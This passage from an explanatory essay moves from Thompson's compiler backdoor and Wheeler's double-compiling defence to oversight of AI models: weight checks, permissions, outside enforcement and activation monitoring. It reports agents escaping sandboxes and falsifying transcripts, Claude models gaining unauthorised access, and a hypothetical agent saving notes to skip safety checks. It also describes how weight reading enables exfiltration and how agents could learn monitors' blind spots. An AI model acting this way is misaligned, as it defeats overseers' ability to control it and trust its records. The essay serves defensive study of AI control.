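1. He added two pieces of code to the compiler's source. The first recognised the Unix login program and changed it during compilation so that it would also accept a password he knew. The second recognised the source of the compiler and inserted both pieces into it.
2. He compiled this source, which gave him a rigged executable, and installed it as the official compiler.
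3. He deleted both pieces from the source.

Anyone who read the source would now find nothing wrong with it. But whenever they compiled it with the installed compiler, the second piece put both pieces back. To do that, it had to contain a description of itself, so Thompson wrote it as a self-reproducing program, like the quine in the first section.

Recompiling the source and comparing the result with the installed executable would not expose the flaw, because the honest compiler and the rigged one both reproduce themselves from the clean source. Both are fixed points, in the second section's sense, of the procedure that compiles the source with a given executable and returns the result. A compiler can therefore pass this self-consistency test whether or not it is honest.

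Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from a program they can't trust. Reading the executable may not help either if the same compiler produced the tools for reading it. Bruce Schneier recounts in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that the victims of Thompson's demonstration examined the executables with a disassembler, which displays machine code as readable instructions, but noticed nothing because the compiler had also altered the disassembler.

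A bug eventually disabled Thompson's compiler. The compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. Its users noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-reproducing part, apparently without discovering what it was for.

### Checking against an independent compiler

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler showed how to detect this attack in a doctoral dissertation of 2009, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which developed an idea of Henry Spencer's. The check needs a second compiler from a different origin. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler should have been produced from its own source by an identical copy of itself, it works as follows:

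1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the independent compiler. Call the result B.
2. Compile the same source again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

B will normally look very different from the suspect, since different compilers translate the same source differently. But if the suspect is a faithful translation of that source, the two should behave identically. A faithful suspect outputs an exact copy of itself when it compiles the source, so B's output, C, should match the suspect exactly. If the suspect contains hidden code that isn't in the source, neither B nor C will contain it, so C won't match the suspect.

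The independent compiler can be slow or even contain faults, as long as those faults don't affect this compilation. An attacker would have to rig both compilers in compatible ways, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. The compiler under test must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, which is widely used in industry.

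A pass shows only that the source code accurately describes the executable. Someone still has to read the source, which may contain faults or unwelcome features. A pass is also weaker evidence when the second compiler is less independent. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler from which other software can be rebuilt, obtained identical results on three operating systems with three versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomed this but noted that it added only limited confidence, because the three systems shared many components.

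### Does this check carry over to neural networks?

The operator can check that an agent's weight file matches its running weights by comparing a short fingerprint of each. Both fingerprints have to come from software that the agent can't change, for the same reason that victims of Thompson's compiler backdoor needed a disassembler from outside the compromised system.

This establishes which weights are running but not what they do. Wheeler's check is useful because people can read the source code once they know it is accurate. The closest thing a network has to source code is its training data and training program. Even if someone repeated the training and got the same weights, reading billions of pages of training text would not tell them how the network behaves. Repeating the training from different random starting weights gives a different network, so a mismatch wouldn't show that anything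 was wrong.

People can check a network's self-report only by looking for agreement with other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, comparing their autoencoders' output with other interpretability methods and with the model's responses to altered prompts. Such agreement is much weaker evidence than a bit-for-bit match, because two methods can roughly agree and both be wrong.

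Using an unrelated model as a check also usually means less accurate explanations, a problem Wheeler didn't have with compilers. An unrelated compiler is as good a check as a related one because both follow the published rules of the programming language. But no published rules define what a model's activations mean, and, as the previous section described, models usually explain themselves and their close relatives better than they explain unrelated models. The most accurate explainer is therefore often the one most likely to share the model's faults. An overseer might use a close relative to suggest explanations and unrelated methods to test them.

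Models also need outside evidence to correct their own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite 2024 research in which language models could not correct their reasoning errors without outside feedback and often did worse after revising their answers. Another study they cite found that faulty reflection can reinforce a model's mistaken beliefs. So even a model with no incentive to deceive anyone can become more confident in a wrong account of itself.

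### Reading and writing as separate permissions

Manheim fears that diagnosis will lead to self-modification, but that requires a system that can act on what it finds. An operator can instead give an agent read-only access, as in the first section's sandbox, and have people or a separate program test each proposed change on a copy before deciding whether to use it.

Read-only access has its own risks. Reading a file gives the agent a copy, so an agent that can read its weights and has an open network connection could send them elsewhere. An agent that can read its monitor's instructions can learn what the monitor ignores. If it can also read a forecast of its own behaviour, it can act against the forecast, as the contrary program does. So overseers have good reason to let a system inspect its weights but not the tools they use to monitor it.

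A system can change itself even when changes to its weights are blocked. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four places where existing systems do so: the prompt, the memory, the weights and the scaffold's code. Suppose an agent concludes from its logs that a safety check wastes time, and saves a note telling itself to skip it. If the scaffold puts this note into the next session's prompt, the agent's behaviour changes even though its weights don't. A policy on self-modification therefore has to cover such notes as well as the weights.

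Separate permissions make review possible, but the reviewer still has to be able to judge the change. If the reviewer approves every proposal without understanding it, the system effectively has write access. Manheim's concern about overseers who understand the system less well than it understands itself applies fully here.

### Do safety rules have to be outside the system?

Zhang and colleagues' theorem shows that a self-rewriting program can remove any rule in its own text, but not that it will (see the section on rewriting). A simpler, practical argument for outside enforcement is that a rule the system can edit protects people only for as long as the system leaves it alone, and people may not be able to predict how long that will be.

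The same applies to records. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts written by the agents. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were all small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

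Investigators could find any alteration to a transcript by comparing it with a second copy stored where the agents can't write. The comparison wouldn't show whether the original text was an honest account of the agents' reasoning, and there is no simple technical way to check that.

Outside barriers can also fail. The sandboxes in the OpenAI test were meant to be one. In three other incidents, which Anthropic reported on 30 July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models could reach the internet because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. A barrier counts as outside a system only if the system can't get past it, regardless of how the test environment was meant to work.

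The monitoring system OpenAI now uses wasn't running during the test. OpenAI concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Henry therefore disputes a physicist's claim that the incident disproved containment and monitoring. The incident counts against containment as OpenAI had set it up, but it provides little evidence about monitoring.

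Outside enforcement still works better for rules that can be written exactly in ordinary software, such as which files an agent may change or which network addresses it may contact. Many other requirements are too vague for that and depend on the model's own behavior. Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It responded by changing its containment and monitoring and by researching how such tendencies arise. A model with fewer harmful tendencies will test the outside controls less often, and those controls limit the damage when its training has failed.

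### Monitoring in late 2026

Developers have so far relied heavily on reading what models write, including their chains of thought. This method misses whatever a model works out without writing it down, and it is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

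This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. The team now prioritises research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including methods that inspect activations directly. Tools that translate activations into text already feed monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. But Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is consistent with the false details that natural language autoencoders sometimes add. Models can also learn to respond to being read, so a reassuring result from such a monitor also needs outside checks.

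These monitors use a model's ability to interpret its own kind of activations, but the working model has no access to the results. They are closer to an outside audit than to the self-editing system that Manheim fears, although a translator that starts as a copy of the model may share its blind spots. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate misbehaviour after it happens, often mainly to find out what the model was responding to.

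The investigation at OpenAI shows that this is far from routine. Henry found that METR's 91-page report never contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". This may be partly because the tools are immature, since Google DeepMind's team had warned that most of them struggle with large models on long tasks in complex environments. But METR also couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it either. Without the weights, investigators can't rerun the model to recover its activations, however good their tools are.
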